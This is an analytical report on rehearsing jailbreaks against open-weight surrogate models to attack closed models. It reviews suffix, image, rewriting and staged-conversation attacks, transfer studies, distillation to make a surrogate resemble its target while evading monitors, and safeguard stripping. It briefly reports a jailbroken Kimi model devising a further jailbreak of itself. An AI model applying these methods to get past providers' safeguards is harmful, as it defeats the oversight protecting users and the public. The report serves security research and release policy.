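# Open-weight models as rehearsal targets for attacks on closed models: release decisions and safeguard investment

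## Open models, closed models and jailbreaks that carry over

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Its weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that hold what it has learned. Some developers, including Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own hardware and alter. With closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Developers train most models of both kinds to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets round this training. Because a jailbreak that works on one model sometimes works on another, an attacker can practise privately on an open-weight model and then try the results on a closed one. This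 possibility is relevant to whether developers should publish weights and how companies defend their closed models.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, put the difference simply in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A model is a helper. Some companies control every dealing you have with the helper, and others let you take it home. (Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, which means that the source code is public. Some models are both.)

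The best closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight models, and the gap is shrinking, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries. That lead is the main reason someone who already has an open model would bother to attack a closed one.

### The layers around a closed model

Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a model, and closed providers use several at once. The innermost is refusal training, in which people rate the model's answers and the model learns from the ratings which requests to decline. The ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and a model's resistance to misuse can weaken from one version to the next. OpenAI observed such regressions in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, two of its 2026 models, and adjusted when they refuse, according to safety documentation excerpted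 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Safety classifiers are separate models that screen what goes into or comes out of the main model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each checking for a particular harm during the conversation. When one detects a problem, Anthropic can add instructions to steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. A closed provider can also monitor things that users never see. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends monitoring the model's intermediate reasoning, which may show that it is about to comply with a harmful request even when the final answer is in code or another language.

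Monitoring and account bans come last. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and reviews the summaries together, which reveals abuse that looks innocent one message at a time. It warns some users and bans others.

Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with a model's weights. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can leave the classifiers off, and no company can notice a pattern of misuse or close their account. An open model can therefore stand in for the model inside a closed product, but is a much poorer substitute for the whole product.

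Providers stack safeguards because each one misses some attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the probability that an attack gets through every layer as *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × … × *m<sub>n</sub>*, where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that layer *i* misses it and the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If the same disguise fools both the model and the classifier, the layers don't fail independently, and the true figure is much closer to one in ten.

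A provider that layers safeguards to stop every conceivable attacker will also turn away many ordinary customers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered under different defences. The number was 8 with no defence, 26 with a separate guard model in front, and 39 with an added instruction that primes the model to refuse.

### What the weights give an attacker

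Some jailbreaks wrap the request in role-play, some translate it into a language that safety training covered thinly, and some add strings of characters that look like nonsense to a human reader. How an attacker finds a jailbreak depends on how much of the model he can see.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the attacker's weakest position query access, in which the attacker submits inputs and receives the system's outputs. With a chatbot, the output is usually only the text of the reply. An attack that learns only from the target's replies is a query-only attack. These attacks are difficult because most replies are refusals, and refusals look much alike. An attacker who changes the wording and is refused again has little sign of whether the change helped. The provider may also be logging every attempt.

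NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. By that standard, most people who download an open-weight model would have only grey-box access, because they have the parameters but not the training data. Jailbreak researchers commonly use "white-box" more loosely, for anyone who can inspect a model's weights and internal computations.

White-box access lets an attacker measure how close a model is to complying, even while it is still refusing. For any input *x*, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and an attacker who has the weights can use these probabilities to calculate a score, *s*(*x*), for how close the model is to complying. An attacker who can only send queries has no such score to follow. Training works by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the model's output. The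 same calculus, applied to the input instead of the weights, gives the slope of *s* for each part of *x*, which indicates which changes push the model towards compliance and roughly how strongly.

An attacker who rehearses on a private copy of an open model also has no account to lose, pays no fee per question, and has no provider logging the attempts. A closed provider's monitoring can catch only the last step, when the attacker tries the jailbreaks that worked on the copy.

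### Surrogates, transfer and uplift

An attacker can develop a jailbreak on one model, the surrogate, and then try it on a closed model, the target. The jailbreak transfers if it also works on the target. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) recounts an early case, from 2023, in which prompts made on two open models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1. But *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict, above all against models with heavy safety training.

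Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which a jailbreak works. The rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets and on how success is judged. Angell and colleagues drew ten answers from each model for each of 10,329 inputs and had another model score every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They then recorded the average and the highest of the ten scores. If a jailbreak draws one fully harmful answer and nine flat refusals, its average is 0.1 and its highest score is 1, and either could accurately be reported as the result. Cruder scoring only checks whether the reply contains a stock phrase of refusal, so a compliant but useless answer counts as a success. The number of tries also matters in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still get past safeguards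 about half the time.

An attack's success rate also depends on the target model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which concerns attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, reports an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

In a made-up example, an attacker has 100 harmful requests and an open-weight model to practise on. He will send the closed model at most 50 messages per request because he expects a ban beyond that.

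| What the attacker does | Requests that succeed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Asks the closed model outright | 2 |
| Attacks the surrogate at home | 80 |
| Sends the surrogate's jailbreaks to the closed model unchanged | 20 |
| Ignores the surrogate and runs a query-only attack on the closed model | 15 |
| Starts from the surrogate's jailbreaks and spends the remaining messages improving them | 24 |

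The open model improved the attacker's best result by 9 percentage points, from 15% without it to 24% with it. The 20% transfer result overstates the open model's contribution, because he would have managed 15% anyway. The 80% was measured on the surrogate and is weak evidence about the closed model.

That difference is the surrogate uplift. To state it exactly, fix four things: the closed model with its safeguards running, the list of harmful requests, the rule for judging success, and the attacker's budget *B* of skill, time, money and messages to the target. Then

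*U*(*B*) = *A*<sub>with</sub>(*B*) − *A*<sub>without</sub>(*B*)

where *A*<sub>with</sub> is the highest attack success rate that the attacker can reach on the closed model while holding the surrogate, and *A*<sub>without</sub> is the highest he can reach without it. For an attacker who plays his best the uplift cannot fall below zero, because he can always leave the surrogate alone. It can be zero even when transfer is high, if query-only attacks do just as well.

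The uplift depends on how many messages the attacker can send. Suppose the provider bans attackers so quickly that they get only one message per request. Jailbreaks developed on the surrogate still succeed on 20 requests, since they need only one message each, while an attacker with no chance to learn from refusals might succeed on 3. The uplift is now 17 points. Practicing on a surrogate helps most when practicing on the target is difficult, so good monitoring can widen the gap between the two attackers even as it lowers the success of both.

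The definition compares having a surrogate with having none, but a developer about to publish a new model wants to know its marginal risk, meaning what it adds when others are already available for download.

### Other dangers of open models

Rehearsal is easy to confuse with three other problems, and the evidence for one often gets cited for another.

The most familiar risk of open-weight models is direct misuse. Users can edit a model's weights until it stops refusing, a procedure known as abliteration. In May 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered in this way, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story. By the autumn CBS News found more than 8,000 under the same search term. The work takes little skill. Financial Times reporters stripped the safeguards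 from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes on ordinary hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Outsiders can't easily do the same to closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT.

An attacker who removes an open model's refusals and uses it directly gets only what that model can do. They have reason to attack a closed model only for tasks the open one does badly, which considerably limits where rehearsal is useful. Cyberattack is the most likely example today. The NPR story points to the most advanced closed models, which can write code to exploit the software flaws they find. For requests that an abliterated model answers equally well, measured surrogate uplift may be large without affecting anyone's safety. If open models caught up entirely, rehearsal would lose most of its purpose, while direct misuse would become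 more dangerous.

An open model without refusals can also write the attacks, drafting hundreds of jailbreaks and revising them based on the target's replies. It doesn't need to resemble the target to do this. Mindgard, an AI security company, saw something similar after jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CBS News reports that the jailbroken model then devised a further jailbreak for itself, which produced an assistant with fewer restrictions. Because the target was Kimi itself, the episode is evidence that a model can write attacks, but not that those attacks transfer to closed models. A fair test of how much a surrogate helps would give the attacker the same writing model with and without the surrogate. Otherwise, the measured benefit of rehearsal would include the benefit of having a model write the attacks.

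Kimi's safeguards were also weak. Mindgard called the initial jailbreak simple, and the whole exercise took a week. That should worry anyone who builds a product on Kimi, but it shows nothing about Claude until someone tries the same input there.

### Two decisions

Rehearsing attacks on open-weight models matters for two decisions, which different people usually make. One is whether to publish a model's weights. The developer makes this decision once, because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses, nobody can recall or contain a model after release. Direct misuse is the natural risk to test first. Around the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the copy still fell short of o3, one of the company's closed models. That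 experiment measured what attackers could do with gpt-oss itself. It did not measure how much gpt-oss would help them jailbreak ChatGPT or a competitor's product, and the resulting harm might fall on a company that had no say in the release.

The other choice belongs to the closed provider, which must decide whether to prepare for an attacker who only sends messages and reads replies or one who has already spent a month working with a similar open-weight model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to several layers of safeguards, so that when one fails another can prevent the harm or raise an alarm, but a company could design such layers for either attacker. Preparing for the better-equipped one takes more engineering and probably means refusing more customers. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the provider can quickly change its decision.

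## How well jailbreaks made on open models work on closed ones

### The 2023 result

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues, July 2023) made transfer a practical concern for companies with closed models. Zou and colleagues used small open models, chiefly Vicuna, as surrogates. A program used the models' weights to search for a suffix, a string of characters that made the model begin its reply by agreeing when added after a harmful request. It searched across many requests and more than one model at once so that the suffix wouldn't depend on the quirks of any one request or model. Most of the suffixes look like gibberish.

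The team then added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent them to closed models. The suffixes worked on more than 85% of requests to GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of requests to GPT-4 and Claude 1, according to the summary in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. They worked on 66% of requests to PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, and about 2% of requests to Claude 2, which Anthropic released that same month. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with about 8% of the requests, GPT-3.5 with 2% and the other three models with none, so nearly all of the success came from the suffixes.

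Those are best-case figures because they pool several suffixes and count a request as a success if any one of them worked. A single suffix got only about a third of the requests past GPT-4.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the attacks often worked on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses. This fits the GPT-3.5 results well, but it doesn't explain why the attacks worked more often on PaLM 2, which had no such link to Vicuna, than on GPT-4.

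Before publishing, the team shared its results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It expected the specific suffixes in the paper to stop working, but said it was unclear how to fix the underlying weakness. In the paper's demonstrations, the attack also produced harmful answers from the public chat versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

### The failures of 2024

Two groups then looked for the same effect more widely and mostly didn't find it. Nicholas Meade, Arkil Patel and Siva Reddy, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), tested suffixes across 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models whose safety training used judgments about which of two answers is better resisted suffixes even when the search ran on the model itself. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers refused harmful requests without a suffix but were easily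 jailbroken with one. Vicuna was trained by imitation, which may be why the 2023 search found suffixes on it so readily.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models that take both pictures and text. An attacker with such a model's weights can adjust a picture until the model complies. These pictures reliably worked on the models used to make them but hardly at all on others, even when two models shared the same image-reading component. They partly transferred only between near-copies, such as versions of one model saved at different points in its training.

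Both groups' results undermine the idea that a jailbreak made on one model will probably work on the next model an attacker tries. They don't overturn the 2023 figures, because neither group attacked GPT-4 or Claude.

### Images against frontier models

Images still attract researchers because they give an attacker so much to adjust. Even a small image has more than a hundred thousand colour values, and a program with access to the model's weights can change all of them slightly at once, whereas it can change text only a whole token at a time.

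Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried to solve the problem that Schaeffer's team had left open. They used Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters, to make a single image that would work with any harmful request on any model. On AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, five other open models that had played no part in making the image complied with 6% of plain requests and 52% of requests that came with the image. Some of that gain came from the wording that accompanied the image, since four of the five models complied about 25% of the time when they got the wording alone.

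The team then tested closed models and, unusually for this literature, also sent each one the plain requests. The image raised the success rate on three small commercial models, from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. It didn't help on larger models. GPT-5 complied with 24% of the plain requests and 26% of those with the image, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 30% and 20%, respectively. All the percentages for these two models are even, which suggests a list of 50 requests. If so, the gain on GPT-5 was one request.

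The 26% result on GPT-5 would have looked like a modest success without the plain requests for comparison. The rate for plain requests was high partly because the team had removed the most harmful requests from the list, both for ethical reasons and to lower the chance that providers would blacklist the team.

Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to model size. In their tests among open models, larger surrogates produced images that transferred better, and larger targets were harder to jailbreak. They think GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are at least ten times bigger than their surrogate, and they didn't have the computing power to try one that large. Size could explain why the image didn't help the attack, but not why Claude resisted better with the image than without it. Two older image attacks also succeeded less often on Claude than the plain requests did, at 20% and 16%, so perhaps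 a strange picture makes the model more likely to refuse.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report much higher success rates on newer models. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a later model in the same Alibaba family, to make images that got harmful answers to 42% of requests on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures average five runs over 13 kinds of request. For comparison, they ran FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful words into a picture and needs no surrogate. It reached 17% on GPT-5.6 and 20% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

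The 13 kinds of request include financial, legal and health advice, where it's debatable whether an answer does any harm. Cui and colleagues had dropped similar topics from one of their lists for that reason. Leaving out these three categories lowers the average on GPT-5.6 only from 42% to 40% and barely changes the average on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For malware, where a strong closed model is worth more to an attacker than an open one, the images reached 44% on GPT-5.6, against 19% for FigStep.

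The surrogate may not account for all of the attack's success. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method also trains two small programs on the replies of each model it targets. One predicts whether the model will answer a request that comes with a given image, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. In tests on two open targets, removing either program cut the success rate by 15 to 31 percentage points. FigStep doesn't learn from any model's replies, so the 25-point gap between the two attacks on GPT-5.6 combines the surrogate's contribution with what the attacker learned by querying the target.

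### Text prompts against frontier models

Text has transferred better than images in recent work, provided that the text reads like ordinary language.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, rehearsed on Qwen3-8B, another of Alibaba's open models. Their program learns which of 17 ways of rewriting a request to try next, and a language model does the rewriting. The program favours rewrites that produce the attention patterns the team had seen in successful jailbreaks. Attention is the internal weighting that decides how much each earlier word influences the next one. The attack worked on 96% of AdvBench requests on Qwen3-8B. When the team reused the successful prompts on closed models, they worked on 64% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 71% of requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

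Lin and colleagues also tried suffixes made with the 2023 method on Qwen3-8B. These reached 2.0% on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

That 2% can't fairly be compared with the 85% on GPT-3.5 three years earlier, so it doesn't show that closed models have become immune to suffixes. Zou's team pooled several suffixes and tuned them on more than one model, while Lin's suffixes worked only 21% of the time even on Qwen3-8B. The published rates fit a list of 150 requests, which would mean that about 32 suffixes worked on Qwen3-8B and 3 of those also worked on o4-mini. That's roughly one in eleven, compared with two in three for the rewritten prompts. So the suffixes did transfer worse than the rewritten prompts, but by less than the raw figures imply.

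*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger surrogate, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The team's program writes invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request, sends them to the surrogate, scores the answers from 0 to 5 for harm, and uses the scores to write better conversations. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with a little more research, and a 5 means a guide that a novice could follow. The program had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 requests. The team then sent 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b, unchanged, to five closed models.

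| Closed model | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% | 25 of 40 |

The gap between Anthropic's models and the rest is far too wide to be chance, even with only 40 conversations. Opus and Sonnet differ by a single conversation. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training for the wider gap. They may be right, but they ran the experiment through the companies' APIs, where providers may also use filters, so it can't distinguish a model's refusal from a filter's block.

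The 70% success rate on GPT-5 is less alarming than it looks, because it excludes requests on which the search failed. All 40 conversations had already succeeded on the surrogate, gpt-oss-120b. The search reached a score of 5 on 72% of the 50 requests, so an attacker who started with all 50 might succeed on GPT-5 with about half. The answers were also worse on GPT-5, where fewer than one in five conversations earned a 5, although all of them had on gpt-oss-120b.

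The scoring is the other weakness. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model under attack, and its scores decided which conversations went forward. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, the search will have learned to produce that kind. The team left human checks to future work. Lin and colleagues did compare their judge, GPT-4, with three people on 100 answers, and it matched the majority on 96.

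### What the experiments left out

An experiment measuring surrogate uplift would need to test how the closed model responds to plain requests and how often a good query-only attack succeeds with the same number of messages. The table gives selected results from each study, starting with the 2023 paper.

| Study | Surrogate | Success on closed models | Plain requests on the same models | Attack without a surrogate |
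|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and others | GPT-4 47%, Claude 2 2% | GPT-4 8%, Claude 2 0% | None |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5 26%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 20% | GPT-5 24%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 30% | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini 64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% | Not measured | None |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 70%, Claude Opus 4.7 17.5% | Not measured | None |
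| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.6 42%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 47% | Not measured | FigStep: GPT-5.6 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 20% |

None of the five studies measures surrogate uplift. Cui and colleagues come closest, because their results for plain requests show that the image could have added at most 2 points on GPT-5 and nothing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for an attacker who sends it unchanged. By the same reasoning, the 2023 suffixes could have added at most about 39 points on GPT-4, and a clever attacker without a surrogate might have achieved part of that gain. Within months, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Patrick Chao and colleagues, 2023) showed that one language model could jailbreak another by rewriting a request in response to each refusal.

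The missing plain-request results matter more for some prompt lists than for others. Most open models refuse nearly everything on AdvBench when asked outright. In Cui's tests, five of six complied with less than 5% of its requests, so the plain rate on o4-mini is probably low and most of Lin's 64% is probably due to the attack. The plain rate is hard to estimate on MM-SafetyBench, the list Zhang used. Cui and colleagues found that open models complied with between 21% and 44% of its plain requests, while Zhang and colleagues, with a different judge and partly different models, found about 5%. The 42% on GPT-5.6 would be impressive if the plain rate were 5%, but ordinary if it were 30%. FigStep's 17% can't serve as a baseline, because other image attacks did worse than plain requests on Claude.

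Most of the targets are also out of date. The closed models in Lin's study date from 2025. The newest target, GPT-5.6, came out in July 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6, which Zhang's team used as its judge.

The 2026 rates also come from controlled runs in which nobody was trying to avoid monitoring and account bans, as a real attacker would have to. Cui's team did face some of that pressure with commercial models, so it reworded its attack to avoid keyword filters. It also removed the worst requests. When Lin and colleagues put Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier from Meta, around Qwen3-8B, their attack's success rate fell from 96% to 72%. A closed provider can run better classifiers and change them without telling anyone.

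### Whether the attacks needed the weights

The text prompts that transferred best made little use of the weights. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' program only sent messages to gpt-oss-120b and read the replies, as it could have done with a model behind a company's interface. Having the weights still let the team practise on a private copy. An attacker could get some of the same benefit from a website that hosts open models without checking how people use them, or from an older closed model with weak monitoring.

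Lin and colleagues used the surrogate's weights to read its attention. To measure how much this helped, they replaced the attention signal with a harm score that GPT-4 gave to each reply, which doesn't require the weights. Success on the surrogate, Qwen3-8B, dropped from 96% to 88%, and the average successful attack took 2.5 rounds of rewriting instead of 1.7. White-box access therefore added 8 percentage points on the surrogate. The team didn't repeat the comparison on o4-mini or Gemini, so nobody knows whether any of that gain carried over.

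The 2023 suffix search relies most heavily on the model's weights, but its prompts transferred least. On Qwen3-8B, it also needed nearly two hours of computing per success, compared with 11 seconds for Lin's attack and 34 seconds for the rewriting method of Chao and colleagues. Prompts in ordinary language probably transfer better because every model has learned from the same human text, while a string of gibberish exploits details specific to one model.

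Image attacks do depend on weights, because an attacker can't adjust a hundred thousand colour values by reading refusals in any reasonable number of messages. Their results have also been the least consistent. One study found one more successful request on GPT-5, and another reported 42% on GPT-5.6 but lacked the control needed to interpret it. If Zhang's result holds up against plain requests and a good query-only attack, images will be the clearest case in which publishing weights helps attackers jailbreak closed models.

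Text attacks can also work directly on the target. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues mention one by Ki Sen Hung and colleagues with a reported success rate of at least 90% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The replayed conversations in Rodríguez Béjar's own study reached 70%, but the two studies used different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker who can query GPT-5 freely may not need a surrogate.

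Strict limits on messages would change that, and the search on gpt-oss-120b gives a rough idea of how much. It reached a score of 4 or higher on 40% of requests after 10 attempts, 74% after 50 and 90% after 100. If GPT-5 is about as hard to jailbreak as gpt-oss-120b, someone who attacked it directly would need between 10 and 50 messages per request to succeed on half the list. Someone who had rehearsed on gpt-oss-120b could do the same with one message per request, if the earlier estimate is right. None of the five papers reports success rates by number of attempts for a closed model.

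## Which open models make good surrogates

An attacker can rehearse on thousands of open-weight models, but most would be poor surrogates for any particular closed model. In the 2024 image experiments, images that jailbroke one open model had almost no effect on another unless the two were near-copies. If only a few open models closely resemble a closed product, the release of one of them could matter more to that product's provider than the release of a hundred others.

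### Similar models share jailbreaks

The broadest test is in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, by Angell and colleagues, first published in June 2025 and later revised for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 inputs on 20 open models: seven from Meta's Llama family, seven from Google's Gemma and six from Alibaba's Qwen. Each model served as the surrogate for each of the other 19, which gave 380 pairs.

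One of the two predictors of whether a jailbreak would transfer was its strength on the surrogate, which takes repeated tries to measure. For most inputs, the ten answers to each input got similar scores on the study's harm scale, but for nearly one in five they spanned the full range from 0 to 1. Someone with a private copy of the surrogate can rerun jailbreaks as often as they like and keep only those that work reliably.

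The other was how similar the two models are inside. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and prompts that it treats as alike get similar lists. To compare two models, give both the same *n* harmless prompts. For each prompt *x<sub>i</sub>*, find the *k* other prompts whose representations lie closest to it in model A, and call that set *N*<sub>A</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*). Do the same in model B. The similarity is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

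*S*(A, B) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*)| / *k*

Suppose *k* is 10. If four of the ten prompts closest to a given prompt in model A are also among the ten closest in model B, that prompt scores 0.4. A pair of models would score 1 if every prompt had the same ten closest prompts in both. Few of the 380 pairs scored above 0.5.

No highly similar pair of models showed weak jailbreak transfer. This is surprising because the similarity score comes entirely from harmless prompts but predicts how two models will respond to attacks. Dissimilar models may still be vulnerable to each other's jailbreaks.

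Transfer also depended on the kind of jailbreak. Jailbreaks that give the model a persona to play transferred far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. This fits the earlier finding that prompts rewritten in ordinary language transfer better than gibberish suffixes.

Both versions of the study tested only open models, although the first is easy to misread as testing closed ones. The 380 pairs are every possible pairing of the 20 open models, and where the team discusses attacks on a proprietary model, an open one stands in for it. Applying the result to ChatGPT or Claude is therefore an inference.

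### Training a surrogate to resemble its target

Similar models often share a developer and training data, so a correlation between similarity and transfer could have other causes. Angell and colleagues therefore made some models more similar and checked whether transfer rose. They did this through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

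The researchers trained three student models, each on its teacher's answers to everyday instructions but not on the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Each student also trained on its own refusals, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards. After one pass through the data, the similarity between a Gemma 2 teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 student had risen from 0.28 to 0.42. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training.

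The team then measured how well existing jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked on the teacher, using cut-offs for strength from 0.5 to 0.9. It also used a version of the 2023 suffix search to make new jailbreaks on the student and tested those on the teacher. Transfer from student to teacher rose after distillation for all three pairs, in both tests and at every cut-off, and larger students produced much more transferable jailbreaks.

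Distillation hardly changed the similarity between teacher and student when both came from the same family, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama teaching a 3-billion-parameter one. Angell and colleagues point out that developers often distill their small models from their bigger ones, or train both on the same data. Models related in this way may already be about as similar as the smaller one's size allows.

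These experiments show that distillation increases transfer. They are weaker evidence that similarity is the reason, because a student also picks up its teacher's style and habits, which might help jailbreaks transfer. Similarity and transfer didn't track each other closely during training, which the team attributes to measuring similarity at only one layer of the model. The study also covered only three pairs, one training recipe and one way of making new jailbreaks.

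If the result holds for closed models, it's a problem for their providers, because a monitor that searches for harmful requests wouldn't flag a customer who collects thousands of answers about recipes and spreadsheets.

### Models that behave alike but differ inside

Two models can give the same answers and still work differently, so an attack built on one may fail on the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this in a simple case where two networks compute the same output for every input using different representations. Its experiments compare attacks that change a model's input, such as a picture, with attacks that change its representations directly. On language models, the representation attacks jailbroke the model they were made on but failed on others.

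The direct attacks did carry over between some models that read both pictures and text, provided the models arranged their representations similarly enough. This condition is stricter than a high score on Angell's measure, which depends only on which prompts are neighbours and so doesn't change if the whole arrangement is rotated. An attack that pushes a representation in a particular direction transfers only if that direction means the same thing in both models.

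The distinction has limited practical importance for attackers on closed products. A customer can send text or pictures to ChatGPT but can't edit its internal representations. White-box access to a surrogate therefore allows some attacks that can't be carried out on the real target, and a high success rate for those attacks is weak evidence of danger to a closed model.

### Siblings, imitators and unrelated models

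Some developers that sell closed models also publish open ones, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss and Google does with Gemma. A sibling model is an open model that has the same developer as a closed product and similar training. Angell's family result suggests that siblings should be the best surrogates available, because they already resemble the closed model, while an outsider would have to create that resemblance by distillation.

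Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, paired four closed models that read pictures and text with four open ones, choosing the closest available relative for each. GPT-4o had no open model in its family, so they used MiniGPT-4, an academic model that researchers often use as its stand-in. They then made jailbreaks on the open models and tried them on the closed partners, with harmful requests from AdvBench.

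| Closed model | Open surrogate | Relationship | Success on the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-Plus | GLM-4V-9B | Same developer | 61% |
| GPT-4o | MiniGPT-4 | Different developers | 55% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen2-VL-7B | Same developer | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 3 | Same developer, related technology | 46% |

Xiang and colleagues report that the chosen pairs did better than random ones, but they give no figures for the random pairs. It is therefore unclear whether picking a related model adds 2 percentage points or 20. Shuffling also changes all four pairs at once, so the advantage might come from just one of them.

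The table doesn't show that surrogates from the target's own developer work better. The pair from different developers came second, ahead of the Qwen pair and well ahead of the Gemini pair. But some closed models may be harder to jailbreak than others, and separating that from the effect of the surrogate would require testing several surrogates on the same target. MiniGPT-4 also has some connection to OpenAI's models, because its builders started from Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

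A newer result supports this. Conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues rehearsed on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked as well on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5. If being related to the surrogate made a target much easier to jailbreak, GPT-5 should have been the easier of the two, unless OpenAI had defended it better. Claude was far harder to jailbreak than either, so a target's safeguards appear to matter more than whether it is related to the surrogate.

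The second kind of release is an open model trained on a closed model's outputs. Vicuna is the best-known example, and Angell's experiments lend some support to the idea that training on ChatGPT's outputs made it a good surrogate for GPT-3.5. The developer of such a model may have no dealings with the closed provider, which raises the question, discussed later, of who should bear the cost.

Releasing a ready-made imitator of a closed model most helps attackers who lack the skill or computing power to distil the closed model into an open one themselves. It saves more capable attackers some work, but the release of a large general-purpose model may matter more to them, since Angell's larger students gave better results.

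Most open releases are unrelated to the target model, and the evidence on how well they work as surrogates is mixed. They're the most likely to fail, as the 2024 image experiments showed. But models trained on similar text may develop similar internal representations, whoever trains them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, sets out this idea, and Angell and colleagues connect their findings to it. If it's right, unrelated models will become better surrogates as they improve, and the gap between them and related models will shrink.

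### Products built on a public model

Many companies adapt an open model for their purpose and sell access to the result. The product is closed, but an attacker can download most of what went into it.

The clearest demonstration comes from a 2024 paper on vision models, *As Firm As Their Foundations*. Hu, Gu and colleagues studied products built on CLIP, an open OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Developers had used its image-reading part in systems for many other jobs. Using only public copies of that part, the team altered pictures too slightly for a person to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. They designed the changes to disturb how CLIP represented every region of the picture.

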